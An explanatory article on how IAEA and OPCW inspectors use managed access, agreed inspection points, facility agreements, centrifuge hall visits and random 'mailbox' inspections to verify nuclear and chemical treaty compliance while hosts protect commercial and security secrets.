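# Managed access: how nuclear and chemical weapons inspectors verify claims while hosts protect secrets

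## Why do inspectors and hosts need rules about what may be seen?

Managed access is a way of inspecting places that contain secrets. The host (the state, plant operator or company whose site inspectors visit) may keep sensitive things out of their sight under agreed restrictions, for instance by covering a machine or closing a room. The inspectors must still see enough to answer the compliance question, which is whether the host is keeping to the treaty. Two international organisations work this way. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states do not turn civilian nuclear material into weapons, and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) polices the ban on chemical arms. Their experience now interests people outside arms control too. *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari) draws on a database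 of 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties to work out what inspections a future treaty on AI would need.

Managed access exists because the evidence inspectors need usually reveals other information too. A camera that shows nobody has opened a uranium store may also film the machinery beside it. A good laboratory that tests a chemical sample to rule out nerve agent can also work out what the plant does make, and how. So a host that complies with the treaty may still have many secrets to protect. A host that is cheating can give the same reason for refusing access, and inspectors cannot tell the two apart. If both sides agree beforehand on what inspectors may see, an honest host can protect its secrets without looking guilty, and a refusal that goes beyond the agreed limits starts to count as evidence of cheating.

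### Who inspects whom

The IAEA, founded in 1957 and based in Vienna, does most of its inspection work under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970. The treaty recognises five nuclear-weapon states (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States), which had exploded a nuclear device before 1967. Every other member must accept checks on all the nuclear material in all its peaceful activities (IAEA safeguards glossary, 2022). Each does this through a safeguards agreement, a treaty between the state and the agency. The IAEA therefore legally inspects states, although the sites its inspectors visit often belong to companies.

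By July 2026 the agency was applying safeguards in 192 states, according to *IAEA's non-proliferation safeguards and industry's role* (Madden, 2026). *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (Xinhua, 2026) reports that in 2025 inspectors carried out nearly 3,000 verifications in the field, collected nearly 1,000 samples and checked more than 24,000 seals, while the agency kept nearly 1,400 surveillance cameras in place. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put the number of facilities above 1,300. That averages little more than two visits a year per facility, so the agency has to rely on cameras and seals between visits.

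The OPCW, in The Hague, is much smaller. It uses about 100 international civil servants to enforce the Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997. They inspect military sites where states store or destroy chemical weapons. They also inspect ordinary chemical plants, because many weapon ingredients have civilian uses. The Convention lists the most worrying chemicals in three schedules. The OPCW has separate inspection rules for each schedule, for other chemical production facilities, for challenge inspections and for investigations of alleged use. Diplomat Magazine reported that the OPCW has carried out more than 3,000 industry inspections.

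### What hosts want to protect

The secrets at risk are usually commercial. Suppose OPCW inspectors visit a pesticide plant to confirm that it is not making an ingredient of nerve agent. The flow diagrams and a sample from the reaction vessel could reveal which catalyst the company uses, the reaction temperature and the yield. A competitor would pay well for this information, but inspectors do not need it to verify compliance with the Convention.

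Proliferation-sensitive knowledge is information that could help others build weapons. The standard example is the design of a gas centrifuge, a fast-spinning cylinder that enriches uranium, either to the low level most reactors use or to the high level a bomb needs. Iraq's secret weapons programme of the 1980s drew on foreign help of this kind. *Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s)* (Rosenthal, Saum-Manning and colleagues, 2010) lists centrifuge assemblies and components among Iraq's imports, along with foreign designs for its uranium conversion plants. An inspector who has seen how a centrifuge rotor is built leaves with some of the same kind of information.

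National security secrets concern a state's own forces. Under the 1987 treaty that banned intermediate-range missiles, thirty American inspectors lived for thirteen years beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk. According to Andersson Sundén and colleagues, their task was to watch every truck leaving the gate and confirm that none carried the banned SS-20. Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. Both governments let the other side's inspectors watch the exit but not the assembly line.

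These secrets differ in who is harmed when they leak, and that affects what a host can agree to. A company that would lose money if a recipe leaked can weigh the risk, demand a promise of confidentiality and consent. A leaked centrifuge or warhead design would endanger other countries, and nobody can consent on their behalf. The Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids nuclear-weapon states to assist any non-nuclear-weapon state "in any way" to make nuclear weapons, so even a government willing to reveal the inside of a warhead would have good reason not to show it to inspectors recruited from around the world. Military secrets pose a different problem, because usually only the host knows whether they are real.

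### Correct declarations and complete ones

A state that accepts safeguards first gives the IAEA a list of its nuclear material and facilities. Inspectors can establish whether this declaration is correct by counting the stock to see if they can account for everything listed. Counting cannot show that the declaration is complete, because the state may have other nuclear material or activities that it should have listed.

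Checking completeness also threatens a host's secrets more than checking correctness does. To check correctness, inspectors need to visit only known places, where a plant operator can arrange its sensitive equipment around a few measuring points. To check completeness, they may have to visit places where the host says there is nothing nuclear. Some of those will be factories or military bases with secrets of their own.

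The model for safeguards agreements, which the IAEA's Board of Governors (its governing body of member states) approved in 1971, covers both jobs on paper. Its opening paragraphs give the agency the right and the duty to ensure that safeguards apply to all nuclear material in a state's peaceful activities. But its detailed procedures confine routine inspections to strategic points, which are locations inside declared facilities where measurements suffice to keep track of the declared material.

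Iraq received IAEA inspectors under an agreement of this kind. After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council gave the IAEA far wider rights there, and its teams uncovered a large nuclear weapons programme. Iraq had declared two research reactors and a fuel laboratory at the Al Tuwaitha research centre. In other buildings there that inspectors had never visited, Iraqi scientists had separated plutonium, converted uranium into the forms needed for enrichment, and built and tested electromagnetic machines to enrich it. Iraq also had larger plants at undeclared sites around the country.

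Inspectors could not detect Iraq's secret nuclear work by checking its declared uranium. Iraq had bought large quantities of uranium concentrate from Niger and Portugal, declared it properly and left it untouched. For its secret conversion plant, it used more than 100 tons of its own concentrate, which was not refined enough to fall under the agreement's reporting rules. The rules also allowed some of Iraq's secrecy about new plants. Under the standard terms, a state did not have to give the IAEA a new plant's design until 180 days before bringing in nuclear material, and several large Iraqi plants were still under construction when the war began.

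Rosenthal and colleagues blame both the IAEA's narrow rights and the way it used them. The agency could recheck a plant's design at any point in the plant's life, and rarely did. It could also request an additional "special inspection" when routine information was not enough, but officials had come to regard that as a confrontational step that needed a compelling case. At least one government had suspected the Al Tarmiya enrichment site before the war. Rosenthal and colleagues doubt that the agency could have followed up such a tip without much stronger evidence.

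Chemical inspectors face the same gap between what a state declares and what it has. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 and declared an arsenal. In August 2026, after the government that made the declaration had fallen, OPCW teams verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs it had never declared, as Asharq Al-Awsat's *OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities for Addressing Legacy of Assad-Era Chemical Weapons* (2026) reports.

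### Secrecy as an excuse

North Korea soon showed how a host can use a claim of secrecy to resist inspection. Its safeguards agreement took effect in April 1992, and it told the IAEA that it had separated less than 100 grams of plutonium, in a single run, from a few dozen damaged fuel elements. The inspectors' plutonium samples, and swipes from the sealed boxes in which workers had handled the metal, pointed to several runs. American satellite images then showed two undeclared structures near the separation plant that looked like disguised stores for radioactive waste. The IAEA asked to visit them because analyzing the waste would help show how much plutonium the country had actually separated. North Korea replied that the structures were military facilities with no connection to the plant.

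The reply had little legal basis. Safeguards agreements allow the IAEA into military facilities when its work requires it (Kerr and Nikitin, 2017, *States' Obligations Under Additional Protocols to IAEA Comprehensive Safeguards Agreements*). The agency's Director General, Hans Blix, formally requested a special inspection, and North Korea refused. The Board demanded one within three months. North Korea refused again and threatened to leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The Board then found it in breach and reported it to the Security Council, which could not make it comply either. The IAEA had detected the inconsistency using its older, weaker rights, but it did not get the waste samples that would have helped to measure the inconsistency.

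Even if the claim of military secrecy was true, the building could also have held the waste. An agreed way to take the sample without revealing the secret would have been useful.

### The Additional Protocol

The IAEA's members set out to repair the system because of Iraq, and North Korea made the work more urgent. After several years of legal study and field trials, a committee open to all member states negotiated a new text between July 1996 and April 1997, and the Board approved it in May. The text is the model for the Additional Protocol, an agreement that a state may conclude with the IAEA on top of its safeguards agreement.

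Besides its nuclear material, a state with an Additional Protocol must tell the IAEA about its uranium mines, fuel research that involves no nuclear material, factories that make enrichment equipment, and the use and contents of each building on a nuclear site. If that last duty had applied to Iraq, it would have had to account for the other buildings at Tuwaitha or lie about them. Inspectors also gain complementary access, the right to visit places beyond the routine ones at a day's notice or less. Wider access brings inspectors closer to more secrets, so the negotiators also had to argue over managed access.

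The Additional Protocol was a bargain between states that wanted a stronger inspectorate and states that worried about the burden on their industries. As a result, it requires regular reports of exports but not of imports, and its lists leave out equipment with both nuclear and ordinary uses. No state has to sign it. According to the IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025), 191 states had safeguards agreements in force on 30 June 2025, and 144 of them had Additional Protocols.

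Having the protocol in force also does not guarantee that the IAEA can settle whether a state's declaration is complete. When the agency is satisfied that a declaration is both correct and complete, it draws the "broader conclusion" that all nuclear material in the state remained in peaceful activities. The EU (2026) told the Board that the agency had reached this conclusion for 75 states in its report on 2025. The agency was still evaluating another 63 states that had both agreements in force.

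The main rights of access now look like this:

| Right of access | Legal basis | Who triggers it | Where it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine inspection | Safeguards agreement; Chemical Weapons Convention | IAEA or OPCW | Strategic points in declared nuclear facilities; declared chemical sites |
| Special inspection | Safeguards agreement | IAEA Director General; the Board can demand it in urgent cases | Places or information beyond routine inspections |
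| Complementary access | Additional Protocol | IAEA | Anywhere on a nuclear site, other declared fuel-cycle locations and, for environmental samples, any place the IAEA names |
| Challenge inspection | Chemical Weapons Convention | Another state that is party to the Convention | Any location on the territory of the inspected state |

A challenge inspection is the only one of these that a rival government can trigger, so the inspected state has the added worry that its accuser picked the site to learn about it.

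### Three tests

Any arrangement that limits what inspectors see has to let them determine compliance, protect the host's secrets, and keep the host from using it to stall. Doing all three well is hard, because a restriction that stops a leak may also remove the evidence, and every restriction that the two sides must negotiate on the spot gives a reluctant host something else to argue about.

Routine inspection at Tuwaitha exposed few secrets and met little obstruction, but it could verify only the declared material. In North Korea, the samples would have done much to resolve the question, but the host stalled until the dispute had become a diplomatic crisis. Inspection at the Votkinsk gate worked best of the three, partly because the inspectors' task was unusually easy. A missile is large and has to leave the factory on a vehicle, and an inspector can recognise a banned one without knowing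 how it works.

Andersson Sundén and colleagues contrast the nerve agent sarin, which has no civilian use, with a cluster of AI chips, which can be used to train a medical model or a cyberweapon. Inspectors only need to establish that sarin is present, but few compliance questions are that easy. With the chips, they would have to judge whether a capability is dangerous, and for that they would need to see much more of what the host wants to protect.

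## How are inspection points agreed in advance?

Before routine inspections of a nuclear plant begin, the state and the IAEA settle most questions about what inspectors may see there. The rules come from the 1971 model for safeguards agreements, the IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), known to specialists as INFCIRC/153.

The state first sends the agency design information about the plant, including its purpose and capacity, how nuclear material moves through it, where the main equipment is, and how the operator measures and records its stock. The agency may ask only for the minimum it needs to safeguard the material. The state can also ask inspectors to read a particularly sensitive document on the state's premises. The agency then holds no copy that could leak, but the state must keep the document available for inspectors to see again.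 If an analyst in Vienna later doubts a figure, the agency has to send somebody back to check it.

Inspectors can visit the plant with a week's notice to check that the building matches the description. The agency uses the design information to divide the plant into areas for accounting and to choose where to measure. The two sides write the result into the Subsidiary Arrangements, which detail how the safeguards agreement will work in that state. The part for each plant, called its facility attachment, sets where, how and how often inspectors verify.

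The IAEA's *Guidance for States Implementing Comprehensive Safeguards Agreements and Additional Protocols* (2016) counts the Subsidiary Arrangements as part of the legal basis for safeguards, but the state and the agency can change them without amending the treaty. They need this flexibility because plants change. An operator that plans a modification relevant to safeguards has to report it early enough for the agency to adjust its procedures.

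### Balance areas and strategic points

The basic unit of nuclear accounting is the material balance area. It can be a whole plant or part of one, as long as every transfer in or out can be measured and the material inside can be counted when necessary. Key measurement points are the places where nuclear material appears in a form that can be measured. They include entrances, exits (including those for waste) and stores.

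Strategic points include the key measurement points and the places where the agency puts cameras and seals. Under INFCIRC/153, the information from all the strategic points combined should be "necessary and sufficient" for safeguards under normal conditions. On a routine inspection, inspectors may visit only these points and may examine the plant's accounting and operating records.

At the agreed points, inspectors can watch the operator take samples and can obtain duplicates. They can also check that the scales are properly calibrated and arrange to use their own instruments.

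According to Bunn's *International Safeguards*, the limit was a political compromise. The governments that wanted highly intrusive inspections were largely those that would not have to receive them, such as the United States and the Soviet Union. The states facing inspection expected nuclear energy to become central to their economies and did not want inspectors to get in the way. The IAEA's previous rules, which covered individual plants, did not confine inspectors mainly to agreed points. They also allowed continuous inspection of any plant that could extract more than 5 kg of plutonium a year from used fuel. INFCIRC/153 instead caps the inspection effort for each type of plant. A reactor, for example, accounts for at most 50 person-days of routine inspection a year.

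### A plant with one secret step

A company may have a process that it does not want inspectors to see at all. If the state asks, paragraph 46(b)(iv) of INFCIRC/153 allows the agency to draw a special material balance area around a process step that involves commercially sensitive information.

A factory that makes reactor fuel containing plutonium might blend powders in one room by a proprietary method. The state can ask for a special balance area whose boundary is the walls of that room. Inspectors then measure the plutonium in every can that goes in, and in every can of product, scrap or waste that comes out. Even a special area has to allow a yearly count, for which the operator stops the process, clears the machines and brings out whatever they held so that inspectors can measure it.

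Suppose the year's figures look like this:

| Plutonium in the secret room | Kilograms |
|---|---|
| In the room at the start of the year | 10 |
| Brought in during the year | + 400 |
| Taken out as product | − 392 |
| Taken out as scrap and waste | − 5 |
| Book inventory (what should be there) | 13 |
| Physical inventory (what inspectors find) | 12 |
| Material unaccounted for | 1 |

Measurement error alone could explain the missing kilogram. If the yearly totals for incoming plutonium and for product each have a standard error of 0.3%, each is uncertain by about 1.2 kg. If the two errors are also independent and the errors in the smaller figures are negligible, the combined standard error is √(1.2² + 1.2²), or about 1.7 kg. The usual 95% range is twice that, plus or minus 3.4 kg, which easily includes the missing kilogram.

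The IAEA's benchmark for plutonium, which it calls a significant quantity, is 8 kg. This balance would almost certainly have revealed a loss of 8 kg from the room, so the inspectors can be confident that no such loss occurred, and they have learned nothing about the recipe or the machines. INFCIRC/153 requires the agency's technical conclusion to state only the amount of material unaccounted for in each balance area, with its limits of accuracy.

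The method works less well in a bigger plant. With 20 times as much plutonium and the same percentage errors, the range grows to plus or minus 68 kg, more than eight significant quantities, so even a perfect match between the books and the count would prove little. Bunn notes that accounting alone is not accurate enough at large plants that process plutonium in bulk, so inspectors add frequent partial counts and rely more on cameras and seals. A monthly balance would cover about 670 kg, with a range of about plus or minus 5.7 kg. A sudden loss of 8 kg would usually show up, but a loss of 1 kg every month could still pass as measurement error, especially if a badly calibrated scale repeated the same error.

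Frequent counts also make a secret step harder to protect. Either the operator has to stop and empty the machines every month, which is expensive, or inspectors have to estimate how much plutonium the running machines contain. To estimate this well, they might need to know how the machines work.

The cap on inspections makes the problem of size worse. For plants that handle plutonium, the yearly maximum is 30 person-days times the square root of the plant's stock or annual throughput of plutonium in kilograms, whichever is larger. That allows 600 person-days for the smaller plant, enough to keep two inspectors there on most working days. The larger plant has 20 times the plutonium and measurement error but is allowed only about 2,700 person-days, four and a half times as many.

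Better scales would not detect plutonium that bypasses the measured doors. If the company brought 50 kg of undeclared plutonium into the room through a hidden passage, processed it and took it out the same way, the table would still show 1 kg unaccounted for, because the 50 kg would never appear in the books or in the count. The balance can be trusted only as far as the evidence that the measured doors are the only way in or out. INFCIRC/153 therefore tells the agency to make use of walls, seals and cameras when it draws a balance area. Inspectors can examine the room while it is still empty, before the company installs its secret equipment, and afterwards point their cameras at the doors from outside.

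A balance also cannot show everything that happens to the material between the doors. This hardly matters in the blending room, but it matters a great deal in an enrichment plant, where the kilograms of uranium can add up no matter how highly the machines enrich it. So inspectors there also make surprise visits to the halls where the machines run.

### Facility agreements at chemical plants

The Chemical Weapons Convention has a similar document, the facility agreement, which the inspected state and the OPCW conclude for a particular site. The Convention's verification annex requires one for plants that produce Schedule 1 chemicals. These are the most dangerous chemicals on the Convention's lists, and states may make them only in small amounts for research, medicine, pharmaceuticals or protection against chemical weapons. A state joining the Convention has 180 days to conclude agreements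 for its existing plants, and it may not start up a new plant until that plant's agreement is in place. Laboratories that make less than 100 grams a year for research or medicine are exempt.

For other plants the need for an agreement depends on the chemicals. The table shows how the United States applies the rules, according to *Initial and Routine Inspections of Declared Facilities* by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that hosts the inspectors. The last column gives the number of inspections worldwide in 2024, from the OPCW (2025).

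| Type of plant | Facility agreement | Notice of a routine inspection | Maximum length | Inspections in 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Always | 24 hours before inspectors reach the country | Set in the agreement | 11 |
| Schedule 2 | Yes, unless the plant and the OPCW agree that it is unnecessary | 48 hours before they reach the plant | 96 hours | 42 |
| Schedule 3 | If the plant asks for one | 120 hours before they reach the plant | 24 hours | 10 |
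| Other chemical plants | If the plant asks for one | 120 hours before they reach the plant | 24 hours | 137 |

Almost three quarters of the inspections took place at Schedule 3 and other chemical plants, which do not need an agreement. Many of these probably relied on the Convention's general rules alone. It seems reasonable to reserve long negotiations for the riskier sites, which inspectors revisit regularly, rather than negotiate over a one-day inspection that may not be repeated for years.

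The U.S. government's *Schedule 2 Model Facility Agreement* shows what the two sides settle. Its 13 attachments cover local details, from safety equipment to photography. Inspectors get unimpeded access to the declared Schedule 2 plant, a broader right than the IAEA's access to strategic points, and managed access to the rest of the site. A company therefore cannot simply wall off a secret reactor vessel inside the declared plant and measure what passes through, as the fuel factory did. Most of the company's protection comes from rules about what inspectors may record and take away.

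Inspectors may not take photographs themselves. They ask a host representative to take them with an instant camera that produces identical prints one after another. The host checks that each picture serves the inspection's purpose, and the inspectors check that it shows what they asked for. If either side is dissatisfied, the host destroys the print in front of the inspectors. Otherwise each side keeps a signed copy. The procedure is slow, but both sides know exactly which pictures exist.

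For an interview, inspectors submit the name or position of the person they want, and the host must produce that person within 24 hours unless both sides agree otherwise. The host may ask for the questions in writing beforehand. An official attends, sometimes with a lawyer, and may stop any question that goes beyond the purpose of the inspection. These rules protect trade secrets well, but they also make employees unlikely to volunteer embarrassing information.

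One attachment lists the records the plant will routinely show. The host marks on each document whether inspectors may take it away, use it only on site, or read it only under supervision. Documents that stay on site can go into a container that both sides seal, so the next inspection team can consult the same versions.

Plant staff normally take chemical samples while inspectors watch. If the inspectors ask, staff divide each sample into at least four parts: one for the inspectors to analyse on site, one for them to keep in reserve, and one each for the state and the plant. The host may have a legitimate reason to refuse a sample, but it must explain the refusal in writing and make every reasonable effort to satisfy the inspectors in another way. The inspectors include the explanation in their preliminary findings, so the OPCW has a record of the refusal.

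The OPCW's Executive Council, its governing body of member states, must approve changes to the main text. Authorised representatives of the two sides can change most of the attachments, and either side then has four weeks to withdraw its consent. The plant can therefore update its interview procedure without reopening the whole agreement.

### How national law binds the company

A facility agreement is between a government and the OPCW, but the plant usually belongs to a company that is not a party to it, so national law has to require the company to comply.

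In the United States, the company can take part in preparing for the negotiations, observe them as far as the Convention allows, and comment on the final text. Routine inspections must then follow the agreement. The company may still refuse to let the inspectors in, but if it has not consented within four hours of receiving notice, BIS will seek a warrant. Under US law, even a willing company needs the government's permission to show inspectors certain military technology.

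Australia's *Chemical Weapons (Prohibition) Act 1994* requires the inspectors' plan and conduct to be consistent with the facility agreement. If a site has no agreement, the inspectors must consult an Australian official and adjust their plan to protect sensitive things unrelated to chemical weapons. The two sides then have to work out during the visit what they could have settled beforehand.

British law makes it an offence to keep inadequate records or to deny inspectors sufficient access. The UK government's *Your company and the Chemical Weapons Convention* warns companies that inspectors may record an "uncertainty" if poor records stop them accounting for the chemicals, or if they cannot see enough to rule out Schedule 1 production. Such findings are very rare, but one would suggest to every other member of the Convention that Britain is not complying, so the government has its own reason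 to make a secretive company cooperate.

### What the bargain costs

Agreeing the rules in advance seems to keep routine inspections running smoothly. Britain receives about ten OPCW inspections a year, and most end without incident or unresolved issues. The UK government credits the plants' good preparation and cooperation, both of which are easier when procedures are agreed in advance. But Britain is a willing host, so we can infer little from its experience about how the same procedures would work in a state with something to hide.

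Under INFCIRC/153, the IAEA normally gives 24 hours' notice of inspections at plants with plutonium or uranium enriched above 5%, and a week elsewhere. Knowing where inspectors will weigh material would not by itself let a state account for missing plutonium, but if it also knows the date, it may be able to borrow some from another plant for the day. The agency can reduce this risk by making some routine inspections without notice, but it is still supposed to tell the state from time to time, where practicable, the general periods in which to expect inspections.

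Negotiation can also be slow, since both sides have to agree on every point. INFCIRC/153 sets a target of 90 days for the Subsidiary Arrangements and gives the state a reason to meet it, because inspectors have broader access until the strategic points are settled. During that time, inspectors checking the state's initial report may go anywhere that the report or their own inspections indicate nuclear material is present. The Chemical Weapons Convention puts similar pressure on anyone planning a new Schedule 1 plant, because the plant cannot open without an agreement.

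A state can try to narrow the inspectors' access later by citing unusual circumstances. It must then promptly make arrangements that still let the agency do its job, and the Director General reports each arrangement to the Board. Other governments will therefore know about the restriction, which should discourage a state from inventing a reason for it.

The most serious drawback of agreed points is that they draw attention away from everything else, including buildings like those at Tuwaitha where Iraq did its undeclared work. Chemical inspectors can look somewhat more widely, because the American model agreement gives them managed access to the rest of a declared plant site, though not to an undeclared factory elsewhere.

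## How are centrifuge plants inspected without revealing the centrifuge?

Inspectors have to enter the halls where the centrifuges run because accounts alone cannot show how highly an enrichment plant has enriched its uranium. Under terms agreed in 1983, called limited-frequency unannounced access (LFUA), they enter a few times a year at two hours' notice, with limits on what they see.

### What the machines do

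Natural uranium contains about 0.7% uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Most power reactors need 3 to 5%, and a bomb needs about 90%. To raise the share, an operator turns the uranium into a gas, uranium hexafluoride, and spins it in centrifuges. The slightly heavier uranium-238 drifts towards the wall, which leaves the gas near the middle a little richer in uranium-235. One centrifuge enriches the gas only slightly, so operators pipe many together into a cascade, where each stage passes its richer gas on to the next. *Timely Verification at Large-scale Gas Centrifuge Enrichment Plants* (Goldston, Walker and Glaser, 2016) describes a model plant in which eleven stages take natural uranium to 5%. The uranium arrives in large steel cylinders as feed and leaves in other cylinders, either as enriched product or as depleted leftovers called tails.

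Engineers measure enrichment effort in separative work, and a plant's size in tonnes of separative work a year. A 4,000-tonne plant can fuel about 30 large reactors.

The same centrifuges can make bomb material. Making enough for one weapon takes about 5 tonnes of separative work starting from natural uranium, but only about 1.2 tonnes starting from uranium enriched to 5%. An operator with a store of reactor-grade uranium has therefore already done about three quarters of the work. Goldston and colleagues calculate that if the operator of a 4,000-tonne plant re-piped one eighth of it, that part could produce 17 weapons' worth a month, fed with the output of the rest of the plant and ten days' stock.

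This is why inspectors in the halls worry most about highly enriched uranium, which is enriched to 20% or more. The IAEA wants to detect 25 kg of uranium-235 in this form within a month. For low-enriched uranium, which nobody can use directly in a weapon, the goal is 75 kg within a year, as Boyer, Gordon and Jo (2006) explain in *Use of Mailbox Approach, Video Surveillance, and Short-Notice Random Inspections*. An annual stocktaking may be enough for low-enriched uranium, but it is far too late to meet the one-month goal for highly enriched uranium.

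A leaked centrifuge design is especially dangerous because a plant built from it would be easy to hide. Boyer (2014), in *Safeguards at Gas Centrifuge Enrichment Plants*, describes centrifuges one to three metres tall that use about a fiftieth of the electricity of gaseous diffusion, the older enrichment method. Manufacturers also have a commercial reason for secrecy because they compete with one another.

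### How inspectors got into the halls

When IAEA inspectors first asked to enter the Dutch enrichment plant at Almelo, they were refused, a former IAEA official recalls in *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards*, from the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL). They could work outside, but from there they could not give any assurance that the plant was not enriching uranium further than declared.

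In November 1980, six countries with centrifuge technology began the Hexapartite Safeguards Project with the IAEA and Euratom, the European nuclear inspectorate, to settle how to inspect centrifuge plants without revealing the centrifuge. The countries were Australia, Japan, the United States and the three partners in the enrichment company Urenco (Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands).

The American contribution shows how wide a range of options the project considered. Gordon, Stewart and colleagues (1981), in *Selection of Potential IAEA Inspection Strategies Involving Cascade Access*, worked through 290 combinations of instruments, purposes, locations and ways of operating the equipment at a planned plant in Portsmouth, Ohio. They discarded most as irrelevant, ineffective or impractical and merged the rest into ten candidate strategies, including these:

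| Strategy | Estimated entry by inspectors |
|---|---|
| Inspectors carry radiation detectors among the machines | Weekly to monthly |
| Inspectors install fixed detectors among the machines | Quarterly to annually |
| Inspectors use both fixed and portable detectors | Quarterly |
| Plant staff install or carry the detectors, and inspectors check their location remotely | Little or none |
| Detectors watch from the roof or through openings in the wall | Little or none |

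The options that gave inspectors the least access protected the centrifuge best, but they left inspectors relying on equipment they could not see. Gordon and colleagues rejected the idea of having a plant employee carry a video camera while an inspector gave directions, because the employee could misrepresent where the camera was. They also warned that even a strategy designed to keep inspectors out might require occasional visits inside to confirm that its assumptions still held.

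The project concluded in February 1983. Menzel (1984) reports in *Safeguards Approach for Gas Centrifuge Type Enrichment Plants* that the members judged LFUA the best solution for commercial centrifuge plants in states under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The operator would let inspectors into the cascade halls within two hours of a request, which inspectors could make during a scheduled visit or on arriving unannounced. For plants of up to about 1,000 tonnes a year, the members expected 4 to 12 visits inside the halls and 12 to 15 routine visits outside them, where inspectors would check the cylinders and accounting records.

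The members also wanted the same approach to apply to every technology holder. This probably made the approach easier to accept, since no company had to open its halls while a rival's stayed closed.

### What inspectors do inside

Inspectors in a cascade hall mostly look at pipes. According to the IAEA's *International Safeguards in the Design of Enrichment Plants* (2019), they check that nobody has rearranged the declared piping, added valves, run an undocumented pipe out of the hall or set up an extra place to feed in or draw off gas. They can compare what they see with photo albums of the configuration they verified earlier. They need a clear view of the pipes between the centrifuges to do this, but don't need to see inside the machines.

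Operators can lay out an inspection route that passes the relevant pipes but keeps sensitive equipment out of view. The IAEA accepts curtains and covers only where keeping inspectors out of a spot would not protect the secret well enough, presumably because a cover over a centrifuge part could also hide a new valve. Operators and the inspectorates agree on the details for each plant, as they do for the other access rules in a facility attachment.

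Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) also measure the enrichment of the gas. *Gamma techniques for IAEA safeguards* describes the test that the project recommended, a go/no-go check of whether the enrichment is below 20%. The inspector holds a detector to a pipe that carries product out of a cascade and measures the gamma rays from the uranium inside. The inspector must be able to trace the pipe by eye back to the cascade, because a reading from the wrong pipe would not show that cascade's enrichment. At some plants inspectors also take gas samples, and since 1996 they have wiped surfaces to check for tiny traces of highly enriched uranium.

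Two hours was probably chosen because it gives a plant time to put sensitive things away but not to undo serious cheating. To make weapons-grade uranium quickly, an operator would have to connect cascades in a new order, install new feed and withdrawal points, and wait for the machines to settle. Goldston and colleagues think this could take days. Reversing it would presumably take days too, so inspectors who enter two hours after asking should still find the extra pipes.

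Cylinders are easier to move, so an operator might be able to disconnect an undeclared one and wheel it away before the inspectors reach it. Boyer, Gordon and Jo therefore suggested cameras at the feed and withdrawal stations that the IAEA could switch on as soon as it announced a visit.

### Extra uranium and the mailbox

The Hexapartite negotiators did not address the case of an operator who runs the plant normally but feeds it unrecorded uranium. The pipes would look right and the gas would pass the 20% test. The accounts for the declared cylinders would also balance because the extra uranium was never entered in them, just as plutonium brought through a hidden passage would not disturb the accounts of a fuel factory.

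The operator would end up with undeclared low-enriched uranium. Boyer, Erpenbeck and colleagues (2010) warn in *Defining the Needs for Gas Centrifuge Enrichment Plants Advanced Safeguards* that a state could use it to fuel a reactor that makes plutonium, or could finish the enrichment in a secret plant. That plant could be smaller and easier to hide because most of the separative work would already be done.

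In 2006 the IAEA was visiting some centrifuge plants 17 to 21 times a year, but according to Boyer, Gordon and Jo, inspectors could not detect this kind of cheating on any of those visits. The agency had begun to address the problem seriously only in 2005.

The proposed remedy combined random visits with a "mailbox", a secure computer into which the operator files declarations every day. Two researchers at Brookhaven National Laboratory first suggested the idea in 1984, for the Portsmouth plant. For each cylinder, the operator records its number and weight, the enrichment of the uranium, the station it is attached to, and when staff connected and disconnected it. The operator cannot withdraw an entry after filing it. Inspectors arrive on a random day, open the mailbox and compare the records with the cylinders at the plant.

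Because the operator has to file the day's record before knowing whether anyone will check it, leaving out a cylinder risks an inspector finding it attached. Listing the cylinder would declare the uranium in it.

Random visits could also benefit operators, who normally had to hold cylinders on site for about 30 days so that inspectors had a chance to check them. Boyer, Gordon and Jo calculated that 14 random visits a year could cut the holding time to 14 days, whereas with 6 visits it would be 32 days. A field trial at Urenco's plant in Gronau, Germany, later showed that the approach was practical.

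### How often must inspectors come?

Boyer, Gordon and Jo considered a 1,000-tonne plant whose operator secretly uses capacity equal to a fifth of its declared size. The plant could make about 4.08 kg of undeclared uranium-235 a day, or 75 kg in 19 days. They assumed that the operator would not risk cheating during the 14-day annual stocktaking, which leaves 351 days a year when it could cheat.

The chance that a visit on a random day catches the operator is then 19/351, or about 5.4%, and the chance that it misses is 94.6%. If the visits are independent, the chance that all of them miss is 94.6% multiplied by itself once for each visit. The probability of detection is therefore:

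P = 1 − (1 − T/T₀)^r

Here T is the number of days on which undeclared cylinders are attached, T₀ is the number of days on which the operator might cheat, and r is the number of random visits. With T = 19, T₀ = 351 and r = 13, P is about 0.51. Twelve visits would give 0.49, so 13 is the fewest visits that would meet the IAEA's goal of a 50% chance of detection.

The next table varies the number of visits and the share of capacity that the operator uses secretly.

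| Secret share of a 1,000-tonne plant | Days needed (T) | 6 visits | 13 visits | 26 visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 37 | 49% | 76% | 94% |
| 20% | 19 | 28% | 51% | 76% |
| 50% | 8 | 13% | 26% | 45% |

Doubling the visits less than doubles the chance of detection, because some of the extra visits would catch an operator that others had already caught. To reach 95% in the 20% case, inspectors would have to visit 54 times a year. The table also shows that an operator who cheats slowly is more likely to be caught than one who cheats quickly, because the undeclared cylinders stay attached for longer. But an operator cheating quickly would have to divert much of the plant's capacity, and the fall in normal production might reveal the cheating.

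Secret production is harder to catch at larger plants. Gronau now has a capacity of about 3,400 tonnes a year, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *URENCO enrichment capacity expansion plans* (2026). If the operator of a plant that size secretly used a fifth of its capacity, it would need only 6 days to make 75 kg. Inspectors making 13 visits would have a 20% chance of catching it, and would need 41 visits to get back to 50%.

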